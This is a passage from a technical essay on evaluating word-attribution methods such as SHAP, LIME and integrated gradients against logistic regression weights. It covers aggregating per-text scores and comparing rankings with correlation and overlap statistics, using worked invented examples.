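This factor depends on the text but not on the word, so the ranking of words within a text stays the same. With $z_0 = 0$, the factor is about 0.231 for a review at $z = 1$ and 0.083 for one at $z = 6$. A word that adds 1.0 to the log-odds in both reviews therefore gets a score almost three times as large in the one where the model is less certain, which affects any average of the word's scores over many texts. The gradient is far more sensitive to the text, with a factor that falls about eightyfold between the same two reviews, from 0.197 to 0.0025.

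SHAP and leave-one-word-out don't scale every word's contribution in a text by the same factor. Suppose two words contribute 3 and 1 to the log-odds of an otherwise neutral review, so $z = 4$ and the probability is 0.982. Integrated gradients from an empty review gives them 0.361 and 0.120, which keeps the ratio at 3. SHAP with an empty review as its background gives 0.352 and 0.130, a ratio of 2.7. Leave-one-word-out gives 0.251 and 0.029, a ratio of 8.5, because the review is still almost certainly favourable without the weaker word. The leave-one-word-out scores add up to 0.28, although the two words together raise the probability by 0.48.

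LIME for text also fits its regression to probabilities when it explains a classifier, as Mardaoui and Garreau note. Their formula assumes a linear output, so it applies exactly to a logistic regression's log-odds but only loosely to its probabilities. A same-model test that aims to recover weights or contributions should explain the log-odds.

### Recovering the important features

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME included a same-model test, which lists the features that are important in the known model and counts how many of them each explanation includes. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated this design with two logistic regressions. One predicted from twelve attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified short excerpts from film reviews.

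| Explanation method | Recovered, income data | Recovered, film reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 7% | 8% |
| Leave-one-out | 10% | 5% |
| Decision boundary | 32% | 9% |
| Anchor | 23% | 54% |
| LIME | 65% | 31% |

Anchor searches for a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, while Decision boundary looks for the smallest change that reverses it. LIME did best on the income data but recovered less than a third of the important words in the reviews. When each explanation could include two attributes in the income data instead of one, Anchor overtook LIME, 74% to 54%.

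The film-review figures are weak evidence about word weights, because this regression had no single weight per word. Ge and colleagues used ready-made GloVe word vectors to turn each word into a list of numbers, then joined the lists in word order. The same word could therefore raise the prediction at one position and lower it at another.

The poor result for leave-one-out is also suspicious. If we replace a word's numbers with zeros in a linear model, the log-odds change by exactly that word's contribution. A recovery rate below that of random choice suggests that the list of important features didn't rank words by contribution, or that the deletion did something other than set the word's numbers to zero. Removing a word outright, for example, would move all the later words to new positions, where they have different weights.

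Ge and colleagues used these recovery rates to evaluate other tests of faithfulness. On the film reviews, comprehensiveness ranked the methods much as the recovery rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their own measure, which checks how small a change to the highlighted words reverses the prediction, reached 0.94. Both figures come from only six entries, one of which was the regression's own explanation, and any error in the list of important features would also affect them.

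### The low scores for SHAP

Two other same-model tests treat the regression's coefficients as the right answer for every data point. In the OpenXAI benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues explained up to 1,000 test cases from each of eight datasets. Potyka and colleagues used three datasets of continuous measurements. The table gives the average rank correlation between the coefficients and each method's scores for datasets in the two studies.

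| Study | Data | Gradient | LIME | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Home loans | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Income | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.215 | 0.319 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Heart disease | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Potyka and colleagues | Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | – | 0.166 |
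| Potyka and colleagues | Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | −0.073 |
| Potyka and colleagues | Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | – | 0.272 |

Integrated gradients also scored a perfect 1.000 in the OpenXAI benchmark, even though it normally returns contributions, because Agarwal and colleagues switched off the multiplication by the inputs. That leaves only the average derivative, which for a logistic regression is the weight times a constant. With the usual multiplication, the method would have scored much like gradient times input.

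Potyka and colleagues concluded that SHAP scores "seem completely uncorrelated with the actual weights" and that SHAP doesn't capture the regression's true behaviour. Other settings they tried didn't improve the results. They suspected that SHAP is poorly suited to continuous data, because Shapley values come from a discrete theory and the software relies heavily on sampling.

However, perfect SHAP scores would probably have done no better. Suppose one patient's measurements are all above average, and another's are below average by the same amounts. Each contribution $w_i(x_i - \text{mean}_i)$ has the same size for both patients but the opposite sign. If the first patient's contributions have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the weights, the second patient's have a correlation of −0.5. The same is true of any two mirror-image cases, so if the data are symmetric around the mean, the average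 correlation between exact contributions and weights is zero. Real measurements aren't perfectly symmetric, so we should expect values near zero, such as the 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272 that Potyka and colleagues found.

Their individual cases fit this account. In the diabetes regression, body mass index has the second-largest weight, 2.855, but the first test patient's SHAP score for it is −0.006. We'd expect a score like this for a patient whose body mass index is slightly below average, though it would look like a serious error if the score were supposed to match the weight. For the first banknote, the SHAP scores have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the four weights. But the average correlation over all the notes is slightly negative, so other notes must have strongly negative correlations, as mirror-image cases would.

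The OpenXAI figures are stronger evidence because gradient times input involves no sampling, yet its scores on the home loans and diabetes data are as poor as SHAP's, matching them to three decimal places. Where the two methods agreed with the coefficients on a feature, they also gave it the correct sign in all or nearly all cases. Contributions measured from zero would have the correct signs too, since Agarwal and colleagues scaled all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. The difference between weights and contributions is enough to explain the low correlations. Sampling error may have lowered them further, which could be tested directly by correlating the SHAP scores with $w_i(x_i - \text{mean}_i)$ for the same cases.

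Potyka and colleagues could reply that contributions are the wrong thing to report. They define a score as quantitatively faithful if it predicts how the output changes when the inputs change slightly, with an error that shrinks faster than the change. They prove that only the gradient satisfies this definition, so SHAP would fail it even if computed exactly. The proof is sound, but choosing this definition already settles the question in favour of weights, because it concerns what would happen if an input changed, which is a different question from why a particular patient got a high score.

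The mismatch would be worse with words. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of reviews and the regression uses presence coding. Its SHAP score is 0.9 times its weight when it is present and −0.1 times its weight when it is absent. A review might contain 200 distinct words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the absent words, 98% of the vocabulary, would have scores with the opposite sign to their weights. The correlation over the whole vocabulary could easily be negative even if every score were exact. Comparing only the words in the review would remove most of the problem.

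### A benchmark based on contributions

In the linear task of *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), five of 20 inputs determine which of three classes a data point belongs to, and the other 15 are noise. The paper uses the size of each input's contribution to the score of the point's class, measured from the mean, as the known answer. The model being explained is a neural network with four hidden layers that classified 92% of test points correctly.

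Katakam's method filters the gradient to keep the directions that matter across the training data. Its average rank correlation with the known answer was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for LIME, 0.64 for SHAP, 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.52 for gradient times input. LIME and SHAP were far apart in the earlier tests but are nearly tied here, which is further evidence that the choice of known answer caused most of the earlier gap.

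These correlations are better than they look. The fifteen noise inputs all tie at zero in the known answer, but the attribution methods usually give them small, unequal scores. A method that did this would get only 0.76 even if it ranked the five useful inputs first and in the right order. The known answer also uses the weights of one class, which a network can't learn from the labels because they depend only on differences between the classes' weights.

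The network is not linear, so this is not strictly a same-model test. The known answer describes how Katakam generated the data, and the network may have learned something slightly different. Because the inputs have a mean of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP would give almost identical scores for a linear network. Their correlations range from 0.52 to 0.64, which suggests that the network's slopes varied even though the task was linear. Each method may therefore fall short of the known answer partly because it describes the network accurately.

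### Why a pass doesn't carry over to a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind BERT and most current language models. It repeatedly updates its representation of each word using the other words in the text, so the effect of *good* can depend on whether *not* comes before it. In a linear model, a word's effect never depends on the other words, and the six methods differ only in their baseline and in whether they report a weight or a contribution. Testing a method on a linear model can reveal a programming error or a badly chosen baseline, but it can't show how the method divides credit between words whose effects depend on each other.

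A small invented model shows the difference. Let $g$ be 1 if a text contains *good* and 0 otherwise, let $n$ be 1 if it contains *not* and 0 otherwise, and let the output be $g - 2gn$. The output is 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Methods that need a baseline use an empty text. The methods score the two words of "not good" as follows.

| Method | good | not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient | −1 | −2 |
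| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 |
| Leave-one-word-out | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP | 0 | −1 |

These scores all follow from the methods' definitions. Leave-one-word-out gives *good* −1 because deleting it from "not good" raises the output from −1 to 0. SHAP gives it 0 because revealing *good* first raises the output by 1, while revealing it after *not* lowers it by 1. All five methods would have passed a test on a linear model, but none gives *good* the positive score that a regression weight would lead us to expect.

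Scoring words in a transformer also involves choices that a test on word counts doesn't, because the transformer receives a long list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, instead of a count. The gradient for each word is also a list, which the researcher has to reduce to one score. They might take the length of the gradient vector, which has no sign, or multiply the gradient by the embedding and add up the results, which gives a signed score. Integrated gradients also need a baseline embedding, and the line from it to the actual word's embedding passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

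Potyka and colleagues argue for gradients only on continuous data, because a small change in blood pressure is possible but a text can't contain slightly more of the word *good*. They argue that gradients look noisy in language tasks because researchers test them by removing whole words, and that LIME is the more natural choice when inputs are discrete. The gradient's perfect score on logistic regression is therefore a weak reason to prefer it for text.

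There is direct evidence, from smaller networks and other kinds of data, that performance on linear tasks doesn't transfer to nonlinear ones. In the Katakam benchmark, LIME's rank correlation fell from 0.70 on the linear task to 0.36 on one with curved effects and 0.23 on one where inputs multiply each other. SHAP started lower but fell less, to 0.51 and 0.47, so it did better than LIME on both nonlinear tasks. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, found a more extreme failure with small artificial images. When the class depended on a product of signals, integrated gradients located the relevant pixels less accurately than random scores did.

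## Turning attribution scores for texts into one score per word

A logistic regression gives the word *good* one weight, but an attribution method gives it a separate score in every review where it occurs. In a transformer, those scores can differ in both size and sign. To compare them with the regression weight, a researcher has to combine them into one score, and several decisions made before averaging affect the result.

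### From word pieces to the regression's words

Transformers process text in pieces, and a rare word is often split into several. In an example from *DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method for language models, *Catalonia* is split into "Catal" and "onia", and each piece gets its own score.

For SHAP and integrated gradients, it makes sense to add up the scores of a word's pieces, because this preserves the total score for the text. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, uses such sums to compare two networks that detect biased sentences in news. *Learning to Explain* (2026) instead takes the largest score among the pieces, which can give a word the wrong sign when some scores are negative. If *turgid* splits into pieces that score −0.30 and 0.10, the sum is −0.20, but the maximum is 0.10. With leave-one-word-out, we can avoid combining scores by deleting all of a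 word's pieces at once.

Summing the scores for a word's pieces or taking their maximum may make little difference in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found similar trends with both methods, although it combined scores over whole examples in a prompt rather than over words.

Leaving the pieces of a word unmerged does more damage. In *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025) explain a network that classifies what students say while solving problems together. They left *walao*, a Singaporean expression of surprise, in two pieces. For the class "neutral", "wal" averaged −0.25 and ranked 14th by absolute value, while "ao" averaged −0.18 and ranked 20th. If both pieces came only from this word, adding their scores would give it −0.43 and move it up to eighth.

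Merging can also join separate words. Ghosh had to split strings such as "tuesdayquoting" using rules that look for common endings such as "day" and "ing" followed by letters that could start a new word, but such rules might also split *daylight*. A safer method is to run the regression's tokeniser on the original text and assign to each word the pieces that occupy the same character positions. The regression's rules for capital letters and word roots then apply to both lists.

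Some pieces will have no counterpart in the regression, such as punctuation, words below its minimum frequency and the markers that BERT adds to every text. The share of the total attribution that falls on them is worth reporting, because these pieces can be important. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) studied a BERT classifier of film reviews and found that at least 12% of the reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10" or "4 / 10". In one group of reviews that BERT labelled negative, the terms with the highest scores were *10*, *4*, *3*, the slash and *2*. A regression whose tokeniser drops punctuation and single characters has no weight for *3* or the slash, so the comparison would leave out some of the network's highest-scoring terms.

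Length limits cause a similar mismatch. Ghosh cut each text off after 256 pieces. If the regression uses the whole review, words after the cut have contributions but no attribution scores, so the regression should use the shortened text too.

### Choosing the class and the texts

The scores must refer to the same output in every text, such as the log-odds of a favourable review. Zaman and Belinkov note that most earlier studies explained whichever class the network predicted. Then *awful* might score 0.55 in a review the network classifies as unfavourable, because it supports the prediction, and −0.55 in one it classifies as favourable. The word's average score could be close to zero even if it always lowers the log-odds of a favourable review. Zaman and Belinkov also tried explaining the loss, which measures the network's error against the correct label. This is also unsuitable here, because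 the sign of a score would depend on each review's correct label.

With more than two classes, each class needs its own list of word scores and its own comparison. In the study by Wong and colleagues, for example, *huh* averaged 0.78 for "negative emotional state" and −0.77 for "neutral".

The choice of texts also affects the averages. Wong and colleagues used held-out texts because a network may have memorised patterns in its training texts that don't generalise. Ghosh sampled up to 100 sentences from each of three groups: those the network correctly flagged as biased, those it wrongly flagged and those it correctly left unflagged. For one network, the average size of the score for *illegal* was 0.35 in the correctly flagged sentences and 0.14 in the wrongly flagged ones. An overall average for *illegal* therefore depends on how many sentences come from each group. A random sample of held-out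 reviews from the same source as the regression's training data avoids this problem.

### Means and sums

Suppose *good* scores 0.30 in 80 reviews and −0.20 in 20 reviews that contain "not good". In the same invented collection, *the* scores 0.05 in 4,000 of its occurrences and −0.05 in the other 1,000, and *turgid* occurs once, with a score of −0.70.

| | good | the | turgid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
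| Occurrences | 100 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Signed mean | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.70 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 20 | 150 | −0.7 |
| Sum of absolute values | 28 | 250 | 0.7 |

Both sums put *the* first by size, and both means put *turgid* first.

No single review gives *good* its signed mean of 0.20. A word that scored 0.20 every time would have the same mean, so the mean hides the effect of *not*. If *good* were negated in half the reviews instead of a fifth, its mean would fall to 0.05 even though the network hadn't changed. A word that scores 0.30 in half its reviews and −0.30 in the rest has a mean of zero. A regression may well give that word a weight near zero too, and both lists would then show the word as unimportant even though the network uses it in every review where it appears.

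Taking the mean of the absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but it discards their signs. A word that scores −0.28 in every review would get the same value as *good*. We can compare this measure only with the absolute values of the regression weights, so a network that treated every positive word as negative, and every negative word as positive, could still get a perfect score.

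A word's attribution scores could sum to 20 over 100 occurrences at 0.20 or 1,000 at 0.02. The sum's natural counterpart in the regression is the word's total contribution, which is its weight times its count if the baseline is zero. For *good* this is 1.0 × 100 = 100, and for *the* it is −0.1 × 5,000 = −500. Word frequency then strongly affects the size of the scores in both lists, so a correlation between them has to account for frequency. The signed mean is the closest match to a weight, since neither grows just because a word is common.

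Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, put the absolute versions into one formula. If $s_k$ is the word's score at its $k$-th occurrence, the score for word $w$ is

$$g_w = C(w)\sum_k |s_k|$$

Setting $C(w) = 1$ gives the sum of absolute values, and setting it to one over the word's count gives the mean. Havaldar and colleagues used the mean to compare two language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, and then grouped the words into topics because people can't make sense of tens of thousands of scores. They also describe a variant that adds the signed scores within each text before taking absolute values. If a topic contained only the word *good*, and a review used it twice, with scores of 0.30 and −0.20, the review would contribute 0.10 in this variant and 0.50 in the original.

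We can also summarize a word's scores without averaging them. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compares the mean absolute value with three other summaries of SHAP scores, using tables of data about people. In a model that predicted whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, capital gains had a mean absolute score of 0.73 and hours worked had 0.43. Yet capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Another summary is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's scores. For *good* this distance is 0.50, so we would notice the two groups of reviews behind the mean.

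If their summaries are applied to text, a word can be among the top three only in reviews that contain it, so counting votes over all reviews would again favour common words. It would be fairer to count only the reviews that contain the word.

### Frequent words, rare words and noise

Sums favour *the* because attribution scores are noisy. When we add absolute values, small errors accumulate instead of cancelling, and after 5,000 occurrences they can outweigh a real effect in a rarer word. Signed sums are less affected, but a slight bias in one direction still adds up, as the total of 150 for *the* shows. Averages can instead favour rare words, because one unusual score can put a word that occurs only once at the top of the list.

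In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) found both problems in product reviews. They used the Anchor method, which here marks a word as an anchor if changing the other words very probably leaves the prediction the same. For one class of toy reviews, ranking words by the square root of their anchor count gave *not*, *but*, *it* and *the* as the top four. Ranking by the share of a word's occurrences that were anchors gave *narrower*, *tipping*, *expanding* and *mouths*.

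Their own formula assumes that some anchors are mistakes. They set the chance that an anchor is wrong to 50%, which makes a word's score twice its share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. The next table uses three words from their lists with invented counts, in a collection with 1,000 anchors and 20,000 non-anchors.

| Word | Anchors | Non-anchors | Root of anchor count | Share that are anchors | Mor and colleagues' score |
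|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 50 | 4,950 | 7.1 | 0.01 | −0.148 |
| broke | 30 | 20 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.059 |
| narrower | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Only the last column puts *broke* first. The formula has a large effect on very common words and leaves the scores of words that appear only once close to zero. Their real list began with *not*, *but*, *disappointment* and *broke*. It was better than the other two lists but still included *it* and *would*.

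The evidence on which formula is best looks contradictory. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, combined LIME scores, then deleted words in order of their combined score to see how far the predicted class's probability fell. The square root of summed absolute scores, which LIME's creators had proposed, did only slightly better than deleting words at random. The mean did much better. But in tests by Mor and colleagues, the mean did worse than the other formulas, and the square root did about as well as the formula they had proposed themselves.

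The two studies deleted words differently, which probably explains much of this. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words that each text contained, so every text lost some. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 highest-ranked words in the whole collection. A list of 20 rare words leaves most texts unchanged, so it can hardly do well on that test, however strongly the network reacts to each word. We can't tell from either result which formula best matches a regression weight.

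The usual remedy for rare words is to require a minimum count. Mor and colleagues tried dropping every word with fewer than five occurrences in the training texts. In the invented collection, this removes *turgid* and ranks *good* first by both means. It doesn't help with the sums, because *the* is common enough to pass the filter.

The filter also keeps words that only just pass it, and Monroe and colleagues raised this objection to thresholds on word counts. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its mean is about 0.13 after five occurrences and 0.03 after 100. The threshold should therefore apply to the texts that receive attribution scores, since a word can be common in the training data and still occur only twice in a small test sample. Both lists should use the same filter, and reporting the result for several thresholds helps.

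We can also shrink each word's score towards zero, more so for rarer words, much as Monroe and colleagues did with imaginary counts. If we give each word ten extra occurrences with a score of zero, the signed means become 0.18 for *good*, 0.03 for *the* and −0.06 for *turgid*. The number ten is arbitrary, but this method avoids a sharp cutoff between words we include and words we leave out.

### What averaging does to context

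Two networks can have similar lists of high-scoring words but use those words differently. Ghosh sorted the 100 words with the largest average scores for each network into categories, and evaluative and emotional words dominated both lists. But one network wrongly flagged 37 unbiased sentences in the test data, and the other only 12. The difference in word use became visible only when Ghosh separated correct predictions from errors. For the network with more false alarms, evaluative words dominated both its correct predictions and its errors. The other network's false alarms involved more function words and words about time.

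Ebert and colleagues group texts with similar scores instead of computing a single average per word. For each text, they take each word's largest absolute score, keep the top five words and rescale the vector of scores to a common length. A clustering algorithm then groups the texts. They tested this on sentences with an artificial rule, under which two inserted terms determined the label only when both were present. One cluster contained all 227 sentences with the pair and no others. Averaging each term's scores would mix these sentences with the ones where the term had no effect.

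In the film reviews, one cluster consisted almost entirely of reviews with numerical ratings, although it included only about half of the sample's reviews with such ratings. Grouping the same reviews by how strongly their words are associated with the predicted class did not reveal this pattern, partly because *3* occurs in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. A single regression weight for *3* would be limited in much the same way.

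Ebert and colleagues rescale the scores within each text because attribution scores aren't necessarily comparable between texts. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the size of a LIME score depends on how many words share the explanation and on the prediction itself. Scores for probabilities also shrink in texts that the network classifies confidently. *NormLime* (2019) deals with these differences partly by giving more weight to a feature's score in explanations where that feature is relatively important. However, some texts do contain stronger evidence than others, and rescaling can hide this.

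### Comparing within each text

We can compare the network and the regression review by review instead of building one list for the collection. For each review, we take the words that both models use and calculate the agreement between the network's scores and the regression's contributions, using the same output and baseline for both. We then average the agreement over reviews.

Suppose 100 reviews each contain *good*, *plot*, *the* and *slow*, and 20 of them say "not good". We ignore all other words. The regression uses presence coding with a baseline of zero.

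| Word | Contribution | Score, 80 reviews | Score, 20 reviews with "not good" | Mean score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| good | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| plot | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| the | −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| slow | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rank correlation with the contributions | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Comparing the average scores gives 0.8, the same as if *not* had no effect on the network. Comparing the scores within each review and then averaging the results gives 0.68, and the individual results show where the models disagree.

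Averaging can also hide agreement between the network and the regression. On the probability scale, *great* might average 0.17 if it occurs mainly in reviews that the network classifies confidently, while *good* averages 0.23 in less certain ones. The averages would then rank *good* above *great*, contrary to the regression weights, even if the network and the regression ranked the two words identically within every review.

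Comparing averages shows whether the two models generally associate the same words with the same class. This is useful for describing how a network generally behaves or looking for a suspicious word. Wong and colleagues noticed this way that *alcohol* counted towards several classes of problem solving, but they had to return to the students' conversations to learn that the task was about road width and the students had been discussing drink-driving.

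Comparing scores within each text tests whether the models' explanations of individual predictions agree. This is closer to what an attribution method produces, since each score applies to one word in one text. Differences in scale between texts don't matter if the measure of agreement uses only the words' rank by score.

This approach is unreliable for short texts. With two words and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the average over a collection of short reviews may be near zero through noise alone. Requiring a minimum number of shared words helps. In long reviews, many words have scores near zero in both models, and the order of those words is mostly accidental. We can instead compare only the words with the largest contributions in either model, but the cut-off is then another choice to report.

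## Statistics for measuring agreement

The regression and the attribution method each give every word a score, and a statistic measures how well the two lists of scores agree. The common statistics can differ greatly for the same two lists. For the six invented film-review words, one statistic is 0.99 and another is 0.

### Correlations

Suppose we plot the attribution scores $a_j$ against the regression weights $w_j$. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line:

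$$r = \frac{\sum_j (w_j-\bar w)(a_j-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j-\bar w)^2\,\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the words. An $r$ of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. For the six words, the numerator is 2.805 and the denominator is 2.837, so $r = 0.99$. *Great* and *awful* account for 86% of the numerator. If the network ignored *good* and *slow*, so that both scored zero, $r$ would still be 0.91.

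Spearman's rho is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks instead of values. If $n$ is the number of words, $d_j$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The two lists, ranked from most favourable to most unfavourable, differ only in the order of *plot* and *the*, which gives $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. The attribution scores of these two words are only 0.05 apart, but swapping them lowers $\rho$ as much as swapping *great* and *good* would. If *good* and *slow* scored zero, $\rho$ would fall to 0.64.

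Kendall's tau compares the words in pairs. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Fourteen of the 15 pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so $\tau = (14 - 1)/15 = 0.87$. The same swap gives $\rho = 0.94$. Because $\tau$ is usually smaller than $\rho$, a lower $\tau$ in one study than $\rho$ in another doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement.

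Adding a constant to every score doesn't change any of the three correlations. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that two people rating texts can correlate perfectly even if one always gives higher ratings. If we added 0.6 to every attribution score, $r$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ would stay the same, but even *awful* would count as favourable, so we need to check the signs separately. In the original data, four of the six words have the same sign in both lists. The exceptions are *plot* and *the*, whose values are so close to zero that their signs may be accidental.

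### Overlap among the top words

People often look only at the most important words, which they find by ranking words by absolute value. The regression's order is then *awful*, *great*, *good*, *slow*, and the attribution method's order is *great*, *awful*, *slow*, *good*. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the first $k$ words in each list, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

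The top two words are the same in both lists, so $J_2 = 1.0$. For $k = 3$, the lists share two of four distinct words, so $J_3 = 0.5$.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. Twenty-one of them considered the set of top features critical, 19 looked at the signs and 18 looked carefully at the order. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into four measures, each of which counts certain features and divides by $k$:

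- Feature agreement counts the features in both top-$k$ sets, so it is $|A_k\cap B_k|/k$.
- Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts those in both sets that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement counts those with the same rank and the same sign.

| $k$ | Jaccard | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement |
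|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Rank agreement is zero throughout because *awful* and *great* have swapped places, and so have *good* and *slow*. It gives no credit for a word that is only one place out. It is also fragile, since one extra word at the top of one list moves every other word down and can reduce a perfect score to zero. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, left it out when they compared explanations of models that predict patients' deterioration or readmission. A clinical collaborator had advised that it was uninformative because vital signs depend on one another, which makes the top features vary.

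Krishna and colleagues also use Spearman's rho and pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. This share is 14/15 for the six words. Without ties, it contains the same information as Kendall's $\tau$, which equals twice the share minus one.

Rank-biased overlap avoids a fixed cutoff. It averages the feature agreement at every depth $d$, with more weight on the top of the list:

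$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

We can think of $p$ as the chance that someone reading down the lists continues after each word. On average they read 10 words if $p = 0.9$ and two words if $p = 0.5$. Because both lists contain the same six words, the overlap is 1 from the sixth word on. If we break the tie between *plot* and *the* in the regression's list by putting *the* first, RBO is 0.87 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.46 for $p = 0.5$, because the lower $p$ gives much more weight to the mismatch in first place. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports RBO, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, each averaged over the test cases.

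### The effect of a long tail

Real vocabularies contain many words that hardly affect either model. We can see how such words affect the statistics by replacing *plot* and *the* in the example with 96 words whose values are near zero. The new words' regression weights are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their attribution scores are separate random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. *Great* and *good* still have the two highest values in both lists, and *slow* and *awful* still have the two lowest.

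| Statistic | Six words | 100 words (expected) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Same sign | 67% | 52% |
| Top-4 Jaccard | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.87 | 0.53 |

We can check the value of $\rho$ by hand. The average rank is 50.5, so the four opinion words are 49.5, 48.5, 48.5 and 49.5 places from it. The squares of these distances add up to 9,605, compared with 83,325 for all 100 words. The near-zero words add nothing on average because their order in one list is unrelated to their order in the other. The expected $\rho$ is therefore 9,605/83,325, or 0.12, even though the four opinion words have the same ranks in both lists.

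Pearson's $r$ barely changes because the noise is tiny compared with the opinion words' values. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) describes the same difference between Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's rho for ratings of how strongly words relate to a sense such as smell. Most words score near the bottom of the scale, where the difference between 1.01 and 1.02 means nothing. Spearman's rho can emphasise these tiny differences, while Pearson's $r$ mainly reflects the few words far from the average.

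The pattern also appears in real attribution scores. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the predicted and measured influence of one feature on another inside an image-generating model. Pearson's $r$ is 0.76 for the part of the model that processes text and 0.78 for the part that processes images, but Spearman's rho differs more, at 0.56 for text and 0.69 for images. The paper attributes the lower rho for text to noise, which determines the order of text features with similar predicted influence.

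### Pearson or ranks?

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argued that researchers should stop using rank correlation to compare attribution methods. Earlier studies had found low Kendall's tau between methods applied to the same network, and some people had taken this as evidence against the methods. Jukić and colleagues objected that tiny differences in score among unimportant words can reorder much of the ranking. Ranks are also unstable at the top if several important words have nearly equal scores.

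Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives *great* 1.00. Another gives the first six words the same scores in reverse order and *great* 0.80. Both score *great* far above the other words, and $r$ is 0.99, but $\tau$ is −0.43.

Jukić and colleagues then compared four attribution methods on four collections of short texts and reviews, using a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Averaged over all pairs of methods, $r$ was between 0.52 and 0.72 for the recurrent network, and $\tau$ was between 0.37 and 0.52. For DistilBERT, $r$ was between 0.28 and 0.36, and $\tau$ was between 0.15 and 0.18. They took the consistently higher values of $r$ as a sign that $\tau$ had harshly penalised minor differences.

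This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $\tau$ is normally lower than $r$ even without a long tail. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the two statistics are related by

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

For example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, two of the methods in the study, had an $r$ of 0.64 for the recurrent network on sentences labelled subjective or objective. The formula predicts a $\tau$ of 0.44, and the measured value was 0.43, so the gap between $r$ and $\tau$ is not evidence of noise. But on the full-length IMDB film reviews, $r$ was 0.60, the formula predicts 0.41 and the measured $\tau$ was only 0.28. Those reviews are much longer than the other texts, so they probably contain more words with near-zero scores. The objection from Jukić and colleagues therefore seems right for long texts, but it explains little of the gap in at least some of the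 short ones.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues also trained the networks with an extra term, called conicity, that pushes apart the internal representations of the words in a text. They wanted to see if this made attribution methods agree more. These are the averages for the recurrent network:

| Texts | $\tau$ without | $\tau$ with | $r$ without | $r$ with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
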